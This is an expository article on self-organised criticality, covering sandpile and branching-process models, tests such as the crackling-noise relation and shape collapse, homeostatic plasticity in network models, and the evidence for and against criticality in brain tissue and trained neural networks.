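# Self-organised criticality in neural networks, learning and evolution

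## What self-organised criticality is and how it is tested

A system shows self-organised criticality when its own dynamics bring it to the boundary between two phases and hold it there, without anyone tuning it. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, three physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, introduced the idea in 1987 with a simple computer model of a sandpile. They hoped it would explain why so many natural systems, from the light of stars to the flow of the Nile, fluctuate over a very wide range of time scales. Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015), in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, list seismology, ecology, astrophysics and sociology among the fields that adopted the idea. Neuroscientists used it to interpret neuronal avalanches (bursts of activity in brain tissue), and the Bak–Sneppen model applied it to the evolution of species. More recently, some researchers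 have claimed that artificial neural networks also reach a critical state as they learn. Whether they do depends on what "critical" means, and the word has a definite meaning in physics.

### Phases and critical points

A phase is a range of conditions under which a system behaves in one characteristic way, as water does when it is liquid or vapour. The quantity that decides the phase, such as temperature, is called the control parameter. Most phase changes are abrupt. Water at ordinary pressure, for example, loses nearly all its density at once when it boils. In *Crackling Noise and Avalanches*, Sethna describes how this jump in density shrinks as the pressure rises and disappears at one particular pressure and temperature. At this point, called a critical point, liquid passes continuously into vapour and the density fluctuates on all scales.

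*Crackling noise*, by Sethna, Dahmen and Myers, models avalanches in a magnet. It treats a piece of iron as a cubic grid of small magnetic domains. The domains all start pointing down, and an outside field slowly turns upwards. A domain flips when the total force on it changes sign, and it then pushes on its six neighbours, which may flip in turn. The control parameter is the disorder R, the spread of the random local forces that represent dirt and irregularities, measured in units of the push between neighbours. With little disorder, one avalanche flips most of the iron. With a lot of disorder, the domains flip almost independently and every avalanche is small. Near R = 2.16, each flip triggers one more on average, and the simulated avalanches range from a few domains to the whole grid, much as crumpling paper makes crackles of many sizes.

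At a critical point, a system's susceptibility, or how strongly it responds to a slight change in a parameter or input, grows without limit as the system gets larger. Systems with quite different parts also share the same large-scale statistics at their critical points. Physicists call this universality, and it is the main reason to expect a model of sand or iron to be relevant to neurons.

This is tuned criticality, however, because someone had to find the value 2.16 and set R to it. A critical point is a single value in a continuum, so a system left to itself would seem very unlikely to be at that value.

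### The sandpile

In *Self-Organized Criticality*, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) argued that some systems reach a critical point on their own. Their model is a square grid in which each site holds a whole number of units. These can be pictured as grains, although in two dimensions the number more accurately represents the local slope. In the usual version, a site with more than three grains topples, losing four grains and passing one to each of its four neighbours. Grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost.

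Suppose a site and its right-hand neighbour each hold three grains, and all other nearby sites hold fewer. One more grain brings the first site to four. It topples and passes a grain to the neighbour, which now has four and topples too. No other site exceeds three, so the avalanche ends, with a size S of two topplings and a duration T of two steps. *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) illustrates a larger avalanche on a five-by-five grid, with 13 topplings in three steps.

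The drive is slow compared with the release. In the fuller account of the model, *Self-organized criticality* (Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1988), a grain lands on a random site, and the next grain falls only after all toppling has stopped.

The pile should settle at the density where, on average, one grain leaves for each one that arrives. Grains leave only at the edge. On a sparse pile, avalanches die out in the interior, so no grains leave and the density rises. On an overloaded pile, avalanches sweep to the edge and carry off more grains than have arrived, so the density falls. The two rates balance when avalanches can just reach the edge. For that to hold on a grid of any size, avalanches must have no typical size. The density is thus a control parameter that the pile's own avalanches adjust. Watkins and colleagues treat this feedback as the most promising mechanism, though physicists were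 still working to verify it.

The simulations matched the main prediction. Bak and colleagues built some piles up from a flat surface and let others collapse from a state that was far too steep, and the distributions of avalanche sizes were indistinguishable. Both were power laws, in which probability falls as a fixed power of size. The exponent was near 1 on a 50-by-50 grid and about 1.37 in three dimensions. The distribution was still a power law after they removed up to a quarter of the links between sites. The idea would need this robustness to apply to anything as irregular as a brain.

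Sites in a critical two-dimensional pile average 17/8, or 2.125, well below the toppling threshold of three. If every site were at the threshold, the pile would be unstable, because any disturbance would spread and amplify. Only a one-dimensional critical pile has every site at the threshold, and there each added grain slides to the end. Watkins and colleagues blame part of the confusion about whether every site is at the threshold on the founding papers, which sometimes used "critical" for the threshold of a single site as well as for the state of the whole pile.

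The result also depends on adding grains slowly. If they arrive too quickly, avalanches overlap and the pile becomes steeper than it is in the critical state. Some critics have asked whether requiring a slow drive is itself a form of tuning, with an outside "babysitter" who waits for each avalanche to finish. According to *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems*, self-organised criticality also breaks down as soon as grains have even a small chance of vanishing inside the pile. Real sand is a poor example of self-organised criticality, and *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality* notes that only some laboratory experiments on sandpiles found criticality. The model therefore establishes that a system can organise itself to a critical point, but not that any particular system does.

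### The branching process

The branching process is a model of avalanches simple enough to calculate exactly. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied it in the 1870s to understand why prominent families die out. Each active unit activates a random number of others at the next step, independently of all the rest, and the average of that number is the branching parameter σ. *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* (2023) applies the process to neurons. The size S of an avalanche is then the number of active neurons summed over all time steps, and the duration T is the time until none is active. The process ignores geometry because its branches never meet. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) presents it as an approximation to the sandpile that neglects correlations within an avalanche. The approximation suits densely connected networks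 better than flat grids.

Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, derive the basic results from scratch. Starting from one active unit, the average activity after t steps is σ^t. The mean size of an avalanche is the sum over all steps:

1 + σ + σ² + σ³ + … = 1/(1 − σ), for σ below 1.

The mean avalanche size is 10 at σ = 0.9 and 100 at σ = 0.99. The largest avalanches grow faster. *On the robustness of scale invariance in SOC models* gives a formula in which the size at which the distribution cuts off is proportional to 1/(1 − σ)². If each unit has two possible targets, the cutoff is about 100 at σ = 0.9 and 10,000 at σ = 0.99.

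When σ is below 1, the process is subcritical and every avalanche ends. When σ is above 1, it is supercritical and some avalanches never end. For example, with two targets per unit and σ = 1.2, an avalanche has a 56 per cent chance of continuing for ever. When σ is exactly 1, every avalanche still ends, but the mean size is infinite. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which a small disturbance grows per step, marks the same boundary. In this process it equals the logarithm of σ, so it is zero at the critical point.

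Di Santo, Villegas and colleagues (2016), in *A simple unified view of branching process statistics*, explain how the distribution of avalanche sizes at σ = 1 follows from a counting argument. If each unit has two targets and activates each with probability p, then σ = 2p. An avalanche of size 1 has one possible tree-like shape, size 2 has two, and size 3 has five. For large S, the number of shapes grows in proportion to 4^S × S^(−3/2). Each shape has probability p^(S−1) × (1 − p)^(S+1), which at p = 1/2 is exactly 4^(−S). The two exponentials cancel, leaving S^(−3/2). At any other p they do not cancel, and the remaining exponential factor cuts off the power law.

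A similar argument gives the distribution of durations. At σ = 1, the average activity across all avalanches stays at 1, although most avalanches soon die out. Activity in those that survive to step t has grown roughly in proportion to t, so about 1/t of avalanches must survive that long to keep the average at 1. The probability that an avalanche ends at step T is the rate at which this fraction falls, which is proportional to T^(−2). An avalanche that lasts T steps has activity of order T at each step, so its total size is of order T².

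So far, the modeller has chosen the value of σ. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) describes a variant by Stefano Zapperi, Kent Lauritsen and Eugene Stanley in which the branching probability changes from avalanche to avalanche, much as the density of the sandpile does. If the process conserves grains internally, the probability moves to its critical value. *Self-organized branching processes* adds dissipation to the model and recovers the critical value, with its exponents 3/2 and 2, when the dissipation is zero, which agrees with the warning about leaky sandpiles.

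### Tests that go beyond one exponent

One fitted exponent is weak evidence, since many models give similar values. The theory of critical points also ties the exponents to one another. Let sizes follow S^(−τ_s) and durations T^(−τ_d), and let the average size of avalanches that last T steps grow as T^γ. Then

γ = (τ_d − 1)/(τ_s − 1).

This is the crackling-noise relation. The chance that an avalanche lasts longer than T falls as T^(−(τ_d − 1)), and the chance that it is larger than S falls as S^(−(τ_s − 1)). If avalanches longer than T are roughly those larger than T^γ, the two chances must be equal, and equating the powers of T gives the formula. For the branching process it gives (2 − 1)/(3/2 − 1) = 2, which matches the T² above. Experimenters measure all three exponents separately and check whether they satisfy the relation.

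Agreement with the formula is necessary for this kind of criticality but does not establish it. An ordinary random walk also satisfies the formula if each excursion away from zero is counted as an avalanche, with the area under the path as its size. The walk has τ_d = 3/2 and τ_s = 4/3, so the formula gives γ = 3/2, which is the walk's actual value. Yet the walk involves no tuning, and no activity spreads from unit to unit. Di Santo and colleagues report that they often met confusion between random walks and branching processes, mostly in neuroscience. They also show that even a low rate of spontaneous activity lets separate avalanches merge and lowers both τ_s and τ_d. A measured τ_s somewhat below the textbook value of 3/2 therefore does not refute criticality.

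A shape collapse uses more of the data. Averaging the activity at each moment across all avalanches of a given duration T gives a typical profile of rise and fall. At a critical point, the profiles for different durations have the same shape, so they should fall on a single curve when time is divided by T and height by T^(γ−1). In the branching process, avalanches of 100 steps peak ten times higher than avalanches of 10 steps, and the common curve is a parabola. For the random walk, the curve is a semicircle, so the collapse can distinguish the two processes even though both satisfy the crackling-noise relation.

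Sethna and colleagues say that if the profiles do not collapse, any power laws in the data are probably accidental. The comparison is demanding even in their own field, where the model of the magnet predicted nearly symmetric pulses but early experiments produced lopsided ones that did not agree with each other. Sethna attributes the lopsidedness to eddy currents in the metal, whose effect fades in the largest avalanches.

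Finite-size scaling tests for criticality by checking how the cut-off of a power law changes with the size of the system. An avalanche cannot outgrow the system in which it happens, so every power law ends somewhere. At a critical point only the system's size sets this cut-off, which must therefore move outwards in a predictable way as the system grows. Bak and colleagues saw avalanche sizes leave the power law at about S = 70 on a 20-by-20 grid and at about S = 200 on a 50-by-50 grid. After rescaling, the durations of sand flow from grids between 10 and 50 sites across fell on one curve. By contrast, a branching process with σ = 0.99 and two targets per unit has a cut-off near 10,000 whether the network has a million units or a billion, because its distance from the critical point limits the avalanches. The test requires systems of several sizes, which a simulation can easily supply but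 a brain cannot.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Published work often conflates three claims: that some quantity follows a power law, that the system is near a critical point, and that the system's own dynamics brought it there. Watkins and colleagues regard this conflation, including the belief that every power law must be a case of self-organised criticality, as a main source of the controversy around the subject.

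A straight stretch on a plot with logarithmic axes is not enough to establish a power law. One also needs data over a wide range of sizes and a comparison with other heavy-tailed distributions, whose tails fall more slowly than an exponential. The 1987 sandpile data were straight over about two factors of ten for sizes and less for durations. In the magnet simulations of Sethna and colleagues, avalanches spanning six factors of ten still gave a slope that had not settled to its final value when R was slightly off the critical point. The definition of an avalanche can also distort the result. *Inhibition causes ceaseless dynamics in networks of excitable nodes* (2013) reports a test on a critical branching process in which an avalanche counted only while activity exceeded a threshold. The sizes kept their 3/2 law but the durations no longer followed a power law, so a missing power law does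 not rule out criticality.

Even a well-established power law has many possible causes. Random walks produce one, as above, and so can mixtures of distributions with different scales. For example, if many exponential distributions have decay rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tail of their mixture falls as x^(−2), although no component has a power-law tail. Sethna and colleagues point out that avalanches of all sizes also appear in pooled data when an experiment averages over samples with different values of a control parameter, or slowly sweeps the parameter through the critical value. In these cases the system spends little of its time near the critical point.

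Multiplicative growth can also produce a power law. Suppose a number starts at 1 and doubles each time a coin lands heads, stopping at the first tail. The chance of getting at least n heads is 2^(−n), so the chance of ending at x = 2^n or more is 1/x. Corral and Font-Clos apply the same algebra to earthquakes. Magnitudes have an exponential distribution and energy grows exponentially with magnitude, so the energies follow a power law with exponent near 1.67. This matters for neural networks because training multiplies many quantities together.

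A claim that a system is near a critical point needs a control parameter and two phases. The best evidence comes from varying the parameter. Activity should die out on one side of the critical point and grow uncontrollably on the other, and susceptibility should peak in between. If the parameter can't be varied, an estimate of σ close to 1, or of the largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero, is more direct evidence than an avalanche exponent. The crackling-noise relation, a shape collapse and finite-size scaling strengthen the evidence, especially when they agree. It is usually more accurate to say "near" than "at", because a finite system, or one that receives constant input, can at best stay close to the critical point, with a large but finite response. This is called quasi-criticality.

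Self-organisation is a claim about how a system reached its critical point, so a snapshot of the system cannot support it. Testing the claim requires starting the system on both sides of the critical point, watching it converge, and checking that it returns after a disturbance. It also requires identifying the feedback and checking that the result does not depend on tuning some other parameter. *Self-organized criticality in neural network models* (Rybarsch and Bornholdt, 2013) reviews a model that comes close to this standard. Its nodes switch on and off according to their inputs. After each run, a randomly chosen node gains an incoming link if its state never changed and loses one if it did. Networks of 1,024 nodes ended with about 2.55 links per node whether they began with few links or many. Larger networks ended closer to 2, and a separate measurement, of the fraction of nodes that stay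 frozen, placed the critical point at 2 for very large networks. Without that measurement, the convergence would have shown only that the rule has a stable end point, not that the end point is critical.

### Neural networks and what might be critical in them

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, made up of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation, and the weights between two successive layers form a weight matrix. In *Self-organized criticality in neural networks*, Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout (2021) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. It had two layers, of 700 and 476 neurons, between the image and the answer, and its non-linear function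 replaced negative sums with zero and left positive ones unchanged.

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss changes as that weight changes. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a program draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient on it, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Katsnelson and colleagues used one image per step, a learning rate of 0.002 and about 3,000 passes through 60,000 images, or roughly 180 million steps. Generalisation is how well the trained network does on examples not used in training, here another 10,000 images.

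Researchers have described five different quantities in such networks as critical:

- In signal propagation, a small difference between two inputs shrinks or grows as it passes from layer to layer, and the critical point is the boundary between the two.
- Weight updates, the steps that individual weights take during training, followed a power law over intermediate sizes in the digit network, which Katsnelson and colleagues interpreted as a self-organised critical state.
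- Weight matrices can develop heavy-tailed distributions of eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches its special directions) during training, and some researchers read these tails as a sign of criticality.
- Sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, often rises during training until it hovers near 2 divided by the learning rate, the value above which steps along that direction overshoot by more each time.
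- Gradient cascades are chains of changes in the gradient that one local change sets off, and their sizes can be tested for finite-size scaling just as avalanches in a sandpile can.

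## How local rules bring a network of neurons to its critical point

A sandpile reaches its critical density because surplus grains fall off the edge. A network of neurons needs a different feedback between its activity and its control parameter. In most models, the control parameter is the number or strength of the connections, and the feedback is plasticity, the slow change of connections in response to activity. No part of the network measures its overall state, so changes to a neuron's connections can depend only on events at that neuron or its immediate neighbours.

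A single neuron's activity over a long period can show which phase the whole network is in. In a sparsely connected network, signals die out and most neurons settle into a fixed state, whereas in a densely connected one, signals keep circulating and most neurons keep switching. *Adaptive self-organization in a realistic neural network model* (Meisel and Gross, 2009) describes the activity as exploring the network and so making its global properties available at every node. Connections must change much more slowly than activity, or the neuron's record will be too short to reflect the phase.

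### Quiet nodes gain links and active nodes lose them

Bornholdt and Rohlf (2000), in *Topological Evolution of Dynamical Networks*, turned this idea into the rewiring rule behind the 1,024-node networks mentioned earlier. It works as follows:

1. Connect the nodes at random. Each node has a state of +1 or −1, and each link has a weight of +1 or −1.
2. Give the nodes random states and update them all together, again and again. A node's next state is the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs.
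3. Stop when an earlier state of the network recurs, because from then on the network repeats the same cycle. Dense networks can have extremely long cycles, so the simulation stops after 1,000 updates in any case.
4. Pick one node at random and average its state over the cycle. If the average is exactly +1 or −1, the node never switched, and it gains an incoming link from a random node. Otherwise it loses one of its incoming links.
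5. Reverse the sign of one randomly chosen link, as a source of noise, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a fraction C of the nodes are frozen, meaning that they never switch. The chosen node gains a link with probability C and loses one with probability 1 − C, so the average change is 2C − 1 links per round. The number of links stops drifting when half the nodes are frozen. Bornholdt and Rohlf measured C in random networks that they did not rewire. Their fitted curve for 1,024 nodes gives about 98 per cent frozen at 1.5 links per node and 4 per cent at 3 links. They started their rewiring runs from these two link counts. The curve reaches 50 per cent at about 2.3 links. The rewired networks settled a little higher, at 2.55, perhaps partly because the simulation cut long cycles short.

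A rule that balances at "half frozen" leads to the critical point only because the drop in the frozen fraction gets steeper in larger networks, until in a very large network the fraction falls from one to zero at exactly 2 links per node. Every intermediate fraction then occurs at that connectivity, so a rule that balanced at 30 or 70 per cent frozen would lead there too. Bornholdt and Rohlf found that the excess over 2 links shrinks slowly with network size, as 12.4/N^0.47, where N is the number of nodes. If that law continues to hold, a network of a million nodes would still have an excess of about 0.02 links per node.

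### Rewiring with noise

Real neurons sometimes fire without input, and they send no signal when silent, whereas a node in state −1 still influences its neighbours. *Self-organized criticality in neural networks from activity-based rewiring* (Landmann, Baumgarten and Bornholdt, 2020) adapts the rule to nodes that are either on or off and that occasionally switch on at random. Each node keeps an average of its own activity over the last W steps. A node that was always off gains an activating link, a node that was always on gains an inhibiting link, and a node that switched loses a link. This is a form of homeostatic plasticity, in which a neuron adjusts its connections to keep its own activity near a set level. Cultured neurons similarly grow more branches when an experimenter blocks their activity and fewer under electrical stimulation. *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural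 networks* (2026) applies a homeostatic rule to deep artificial networks.

Landmann and colleagues started some networks of 1,000 nodes with no links and others with two activating and two inhibiting links per node. Both kinds reached a similar steady state. In the run from no links, the branching parameter fluctuated around 1.10, with a spread of 0.11. Since its critical value can differ from 1 in a network with structure, they also examined avalanches. They copied a network, flipped one node in the copy and counted the nodes whose states differed until the two networks agreed again. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with exponent 1.61, and durations followed one with exponent 2.05. The profiles of avalanches of different durations also collapsed onto one curve.

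The rule fails if the averaging window, W, is too long for the amount of noise. An isolated node that switches on by chance even once during the window counts as active and does not gain a new link, so the network never connects. By the paper's formula, W must stay below about 15,000 steps at the noise level of the main simulations, where the parameter β is 10. Halving β to 5, which means more noise, lowers the limit to about 100 steps. The network therefore converges over a broad range of settings, but not all.

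In *Avalanches in self-organized critical neural networks* (2014), Rybarsch and Bornholdt use a related rule, which adds or removes one incoming link at a random node and keeps the change only if it raises the average correlation between the node's activity and that of its inputs. Networks moved towards a branching parameter of 1 whether they began with no links or four per node. The avalanche statistics are weaker evidence of self-organisation because Rybarsch and Bornholdt analysed only snapshots in which the branching parameter was already within 0.01 of 1.

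### Rules based on the order of firing

Meisel and Gross used spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse (a connection between two neurons) changes according to which neuron fires first. In their model, 80 per cent of the neurons are excitatory and make their targets more likely to fire, while 20 per cent are inhibitory and make their targets less likely to fire. The simulation runs until the neurons have fired 100 times on average or have all stopped firing. It then picks a random pair of neurons and creates a synapse from one to the other if the first tended to fire shortly before the second. Otherwise, it deletes any existing synapse from the first to the second.

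Networks that started with different numbers of connections all approached about 2.6 per neuron. To test whether this was a critical point, Meisel and Gross switched the plasticity off and varied the connectivity of random networks by hand. Above about 2.5 connections per neuron, the neurons began to fire in synchrony, and the onset was sharper in larger networks. The plasticity rule added connections below this value and removed them above it. This is good evidence that feedback moves the network towards a transition, although the power law in the correlations between neurons covered only a factor of ten.

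The model used synapses about 400 times stronger than real ones to keep the number of connections manageable. Extrapolating to a realistic strength gives roughly 40,000 synapses per neuron, against about 10,000 in the cortex. The agreement is encouraging at most, because the extrapolation is so large.

Which critical point a neural network approaches depends on the local rule. Activity-based rules approach the transition between frozen and switching networks, while others approach the onset of synchrony. Meisel and Gross suggested that a network with both kinds of plasticity might reach both transitions at once. Sormunen, Gross and Saramäki (2025), in *Self-organization to multicriticality*, showed that something like this is possible in a network of 50 coupled oscillators. One pair of rules responded to the size of a node's own oscillations, and another to the difference between a node's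 average state and its neighbours'. The network first reached the onset of oscillation, then drifted along it until it also reached the onset of spatial patterns. But it had to start on the supercritical side of both transitions, and some networks did not reach the second in the time simulated.

### Synapses that tire and recover

Rewiring is slow, but a synapse can also weaken within a single burst of activity. It transmits signals by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter, and its effect weakens when the supply runs low. Levina, Herrmann and Geisel (2007) modelled a network with this property in *Dynamical Synapses Causing Self-Organized Criticality in Neural Networks*. Every neuron connects to every other, adds up its inputs until it reaches a threshold, and then fires. Each time it fires, its outgoing synapses lose a fraction u (one fifth) of their strength. Between firings they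 recover towards a maximum proportional to a parameter α. Each synapse therefore responds only to the firing of the neuron that feeds it.

If the synapses had a fixed strength, a very large network would be critical only at an effective strength of 1, where each firing triggers one more on average. Recovery and fatigue provide a feedback. Strong synapses cause long avalanches, long avalanches make neurons fire more often, and frequent firing leaves the synapses less time to recover. In the equations for a very large network, the average strength is 1 when the mean interval between a neuron's firings, as a fraction of the recovery time, equals

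ln[(α − 1 + u)/(α − 1)].

With u = 0.2, raising α from 1.4 to 2 shortens the interval from 0.41 to 0.18, so the neurons fire more than twice as often, but the average strength stays at 1. Levina and colleagues concluded that an infinitely large network is critical for every α of 1 or more. They also calculated that the average returns to its balance point after all the synapses are disturbed. In simulations of 300 neurons, the critical range was much narrower. Avalanches looked subcritical below α = 1.3, critical near 1.4 and supercritical above 1.6.

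### The objection from conservation

A toppling site in a sandpile passes on every grain it loses, but signals between neurons weaken on the way. Juan Bonachela and Miguel Muñoz argue in *Self-organization without conservation* that this difference rules out true self-organised criticality in a broad class of models. In a simple diffusing system with loss rate ε, fluctuations are correlated only over a distance proportional to 1/√ε, however large the system is. Some process can replace what is lost, as trees grow back after a forest fire or synapses recover after firing. But replacement must exactly equal loss, and someone has to tune it unless a further mechanism does so. Otherwise, recovery repeatedly pushes the system into the supercritical phase, and a large avalanche returns it to the subcritical phase. Bonachela and Muñoz call this cycle self-organised quasi-criticality.

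They and two colleagues then simulated the tiring synapses of Levina and colleagues in a companion paper, also titled *Self-organization without conservation*. In networks of 1,000 neurons, avalanches had a fixed cut-off at α = 0.9, and very large avalanches were too common at α = 1.9. The cut-off increased with network size, as finite-size scaling requires, only near α = 1.4. The average synaptic strength also kept varying over time, and the width of this variation did not shrink in larger networks.

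The two groups disagree about one averaging step. Levina and colleagues treated each avalanche as if every synapse had the average strength. That would be accurate if the strengths at successive firings were independent, but in the simulations they rose together over several avalanches and then fell together in a large one. At α = 4 the average strength at the moment of firing was very close to 1, yet individual avalanches were either subcritical or supercritical. Similarly, a network that alternates between strengths of 0.9 and 1.1 averages 1 but is almost never at 1. The objection therefore refutes the claim that any α of 1 or more is enough for criticality. Approximate power laws could still occur over a fairly wide range of α, and these may be enough to explain recordings from brain tissue.

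### Replies to the objection

One response is to restore the balance inside each neuron. Levina and colleagues added a leak to their neurons, and the avalanche sizes still followed a power law if a constant current made up for the loss. However, the current had to depend on the leak, and the model includes no mechanism for setting it to the right value. Rybarsch and Bornholdt mention another response, by Millman and colleagues (2010), who linked self-organised criticality in networks of leaky neurons to alternating between states of high and low activity.

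Slow homeostatic rules are a better solution, and *Self-organization without conservation* names homeostasis and adaptation as possible explanations if neuronal avalanches are truly critical. In the rule of Bornholdt and Rohlf, each round changes the average number of links per node by only 1/N, whereas one large avalanche in the model of Levina and colleagues weakens synapses throughout the network. The swings around the balance point should therefore shrink as a rewired network grows. The average converges to 2 links, but confirming that the swings shrink would also require measuring how the spread around that average changes with network size.

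Chae (2026), in *Self-Organized Criticality from Protected Mean-Field Dynamics*, makes a more general argument for homeostasis, using field theory, a set of methods for calculating how noise alters a system's behaviour at longer and longer time scales. The model feeds a network's output back into its input and weakens the feedback as activity grows. Chae reduces the network to a single variable r, the overall strength of its activity, which changes at the rate

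dr/dt = r × [−1 + λ/(1 + κ(r² − 1))] + noise.

Here −1 represents leakage, λ is the strength of the feedback, and κ is how sharply homeostasis restrains it. A small disturbance to steady activity neither grows nor shrinks when λ + κ = 1. The pairs of values that satisfy this equation form the critical surface. Chae argues that noise does not destroy the critical surface, because homeostasis also limits the size of the fluctuations and so keeps the correction from noise finite. A simple calculation instead gives a correction that grows without limit near the surface, which would suggest that noise destroys it.

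A surface can survive noise without attracting the network, so Chae lets λ and κ change slowly. The rule for λ, which rests on the assumption that adaptation reduces departures from r = 1, brings λ to 1. The rule for κ brings the variance of r to a chosen target. At the end point, small disturbances shrink at a rate of 2κ, where κ equals the noise strength divided by twice the target variance. Because this value is above zero, the network stops short of the surface on which disturbances persist, at a distance that depends on the target. Chae calls this self-organised criticality, but it is quasi-criticality, reached without cycling between phases but with a target variance that is an input to the model. A related theory, *Cognitive Field Theory* (2026), describes its homeostatic state as near-critical, not exactly critical.

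### Reliable responses from changing synapses

Plasticity that never stops could erase whatever a network has learned. In the visual cortex of mice, the set of neurons that respond to a given image changes from day to day, which neuroscientists call representational drift, while the relations between the responses to different images are more stable. A model of 1,000 spiking neurons suggests how homeostasis might limit this drift. When an inhibitory neuron in the model fires, its synapse onto an excitatory neuron strengthens if the excitatory neuron has recently been more active than a set level, and weakens if it has been less active. Starting from random synaptic strengths, the network settled into a state whose avalanches nearly satisfied the crackling-noise relation.

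The synapses kept changing in this state, and so did which neurons responded to each signal. But the angles between the network's responses to different signals stayed within a limited range over time. In a comparison network, each synapse changed by random amounts drawn from the same distribution as in the original network. There the drift accumulated, and the relations between responses were not preserved. The random changes also made the network slightly subcritical, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of criticality from that of homeostasis.

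Varying how long inhibitory signals last is a more direct test because it leaves the homeostatic rule unchanged. Avalanche durations were closest to a power law when the signals decayed over about 6 milliseconds. Near this value, the synapses also changed least, and a single decoder was best at identifying signals from the network's responses at different times. Shorter decay times left the network subcritical, and longer ones made it supercritical. The starting strengths of the inhibitory synapses did not matter, but no rule in the model adjusts the decay time, so the critical state linked to reliable responses is partly tuned.

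## Whether living brains operate near a critical point

In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported avalanches in living brain tissue. They grew seven slices of rat cortex for about four weeks, each on a grid of 60 electrodes set 0.2 millimetres apart, and recorded 70 hours of spontaneous activity. Each electrode measured the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many nearby neurons. A sharp negative peak probably means a group of those neurons fired almost together. Beggs and Plenz counted a peak as an event if it exceeded about three standard deviations of the noise.

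They then divided the recording into bins of about 4 milliseconds. An avalanche was an unbroken run of bins that each contained at least one event, with an empty bin before and after. Its size was the number of electrodes that became active, and its duration was the number of bins.

Avalanche sizes followed a power law with exponent 1.50. The distribution of durations also followed a power law at first, with an exponent close to 2, then fell off faster. Both exponents match those of a critical branching process. Beggs and Plenz also estimated the branching parameter σ from the first two bins of each avalanche. When one electrode started an avalanche, an average of 1.04 electrodes were active in the next bin. Randomly shifting the events by up to 4 milliseconds lowered this average to 0.7, so it depended on the precise timing of the activity.

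Bin width matters because wide time bins merge separate avalanches and narrow ones split single avalanches. Beggs and Plenz set the width to the average interval between events on the array, and at nearly that width both σ and the size exponent took their critical values. This agreement is stronger evidence of criticality than either value alone, but because σ depends on bin width, σ = 1 partly reflects the method of analysis.

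Beggs and Plenz came closer to varying the control parameter when they used picrotoxin to block inhibition in three cultures. Avalanche sizes stopped following a power law, and most avalanches were either very small or spread across the whole array, as in epileptic tissue. The power law returned after they washed the drug out.

The main weakness is the short range of avalanche sizes. The power law ended near 60 electrodes, and at 30 or 15 when the analysis used half or a quarter of the array. Beggs and Plenz inferred that it would continue indefinitely on an infinite array. But finite-size scaling requires changing the size of the system, and they had changed only how much of it they analysed. If each electrode counts as one unit, a branching process with σ = 0.98 has a cut-off near 2,500, so they could not have distinguished it from a critical one with 60 electrodes.

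Other distributions can also look like power laws over so short a range. Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011), in *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, found that a power law fitted avalanche sizes significantly better than an exponential, a lognormal or a gamma distribution. Nima Dehghani warns that such comparisons depend on the range fitted. Some analyses leave out avalanches larger than the number of electrodes, which can occur when an avalanche returns to the same electrode. Leaving them out can change how well a power law appears to fit.

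### Exponent relations and the models that imitate them

Later experiments tested the relations between several exponents. In *The scale-invariant, temporal profile of neuronal avalanches in relation to cortical γ–oscillations*, Miller, Yu and Plenz (2019) recorded from awake monkeys and averaged the profiles of avalanches lasting up to hundreds of milliseconds. The profiles were symmetrical parabolas, and they collapsed onto one curve with a scaling exponent γ close to 2. Each result is predicted by a critical branching process but not by a random walk.

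Recordings of spikes, the electrical pulses of individual neurons, gave less clear results. Quanta Magazine (2019) describes work by Mauro Copelli, Pedro Carelli and colleagues on anaesthetised rats, whose cortex drifts between patterns of activity. The avalanches satisfied the crackling-noise relation at one point in this range, although the exponents differed from those of the branching process. This point lay between synchronous and incoherent firing, rather than between low and high activity, so it resembles the onset of synchrony that Meisel and Gross found in their model. In freely moving mice, the relation held only some of the time.

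Keith Hengen, a neuroscientist at Washington University in St. Louis, said in the university's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019) that simple power laws "can pop out of random noise", whereas the crackling-noise relation between exponents was so far "the only true signature of criticality".

Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed that this confidence was misplaced by applying the method of Copelli's group to two systems that are not critical. One was the Brunel network, a standard model of randomly connected excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the other was a purely random process designed to imitate such a network. A power law passed the comparison with a lognormal in all 32,000 simulated distributions. The exponents also satisfied the crackling-noise relation over a continuous range of fitting limits.

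The relation fails as a test here because it concerns the tails of the distributions in a very large system, whereas experimenters have to fit short avalanches. The original analysis sometimes stopped at durations of only 15 to 25 bins. Touboul and Destexhe expect their non-critical systems to violate the relation in the tails, but experiments rarely record enough large avalanches to check. Touboul and Destexhe also found it odd that cultured slices and deeply anaesthetised animals passed the same test as awake ones, if criticality is supposed to support thought.

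Copelli's group responded by simulating critical models of the same class as the branching process. They recorded only a sample of the model neurons and analysed the output exactly as they had analysed the rat data. This changed the apparent exponents to roughly the measured ones, but only when the model was very close to its transition. The unexpected exponents are therefore compatible with an ordinary critical branching process. However, this result does not rule out the non-critical explanations, because non-critical models can also match the data.

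Signs of criticality that do not involve avalanches face a similar difficulty. In *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*, Mora and Bialek (2010) complained that much earlier work on biological criticality was "at the level of metaphor". They favoured fitting a statistical model to neurons' firing patterns and then testing whether the model is at a critical point. One sign that it is would be Zipf's law, in which a pattern's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. When the law holds, the logarithm of the number of available patterns rises linearly with how improbable they are. This relationship is exceptional, and in equilibrium physics it corresponds to a critical point.

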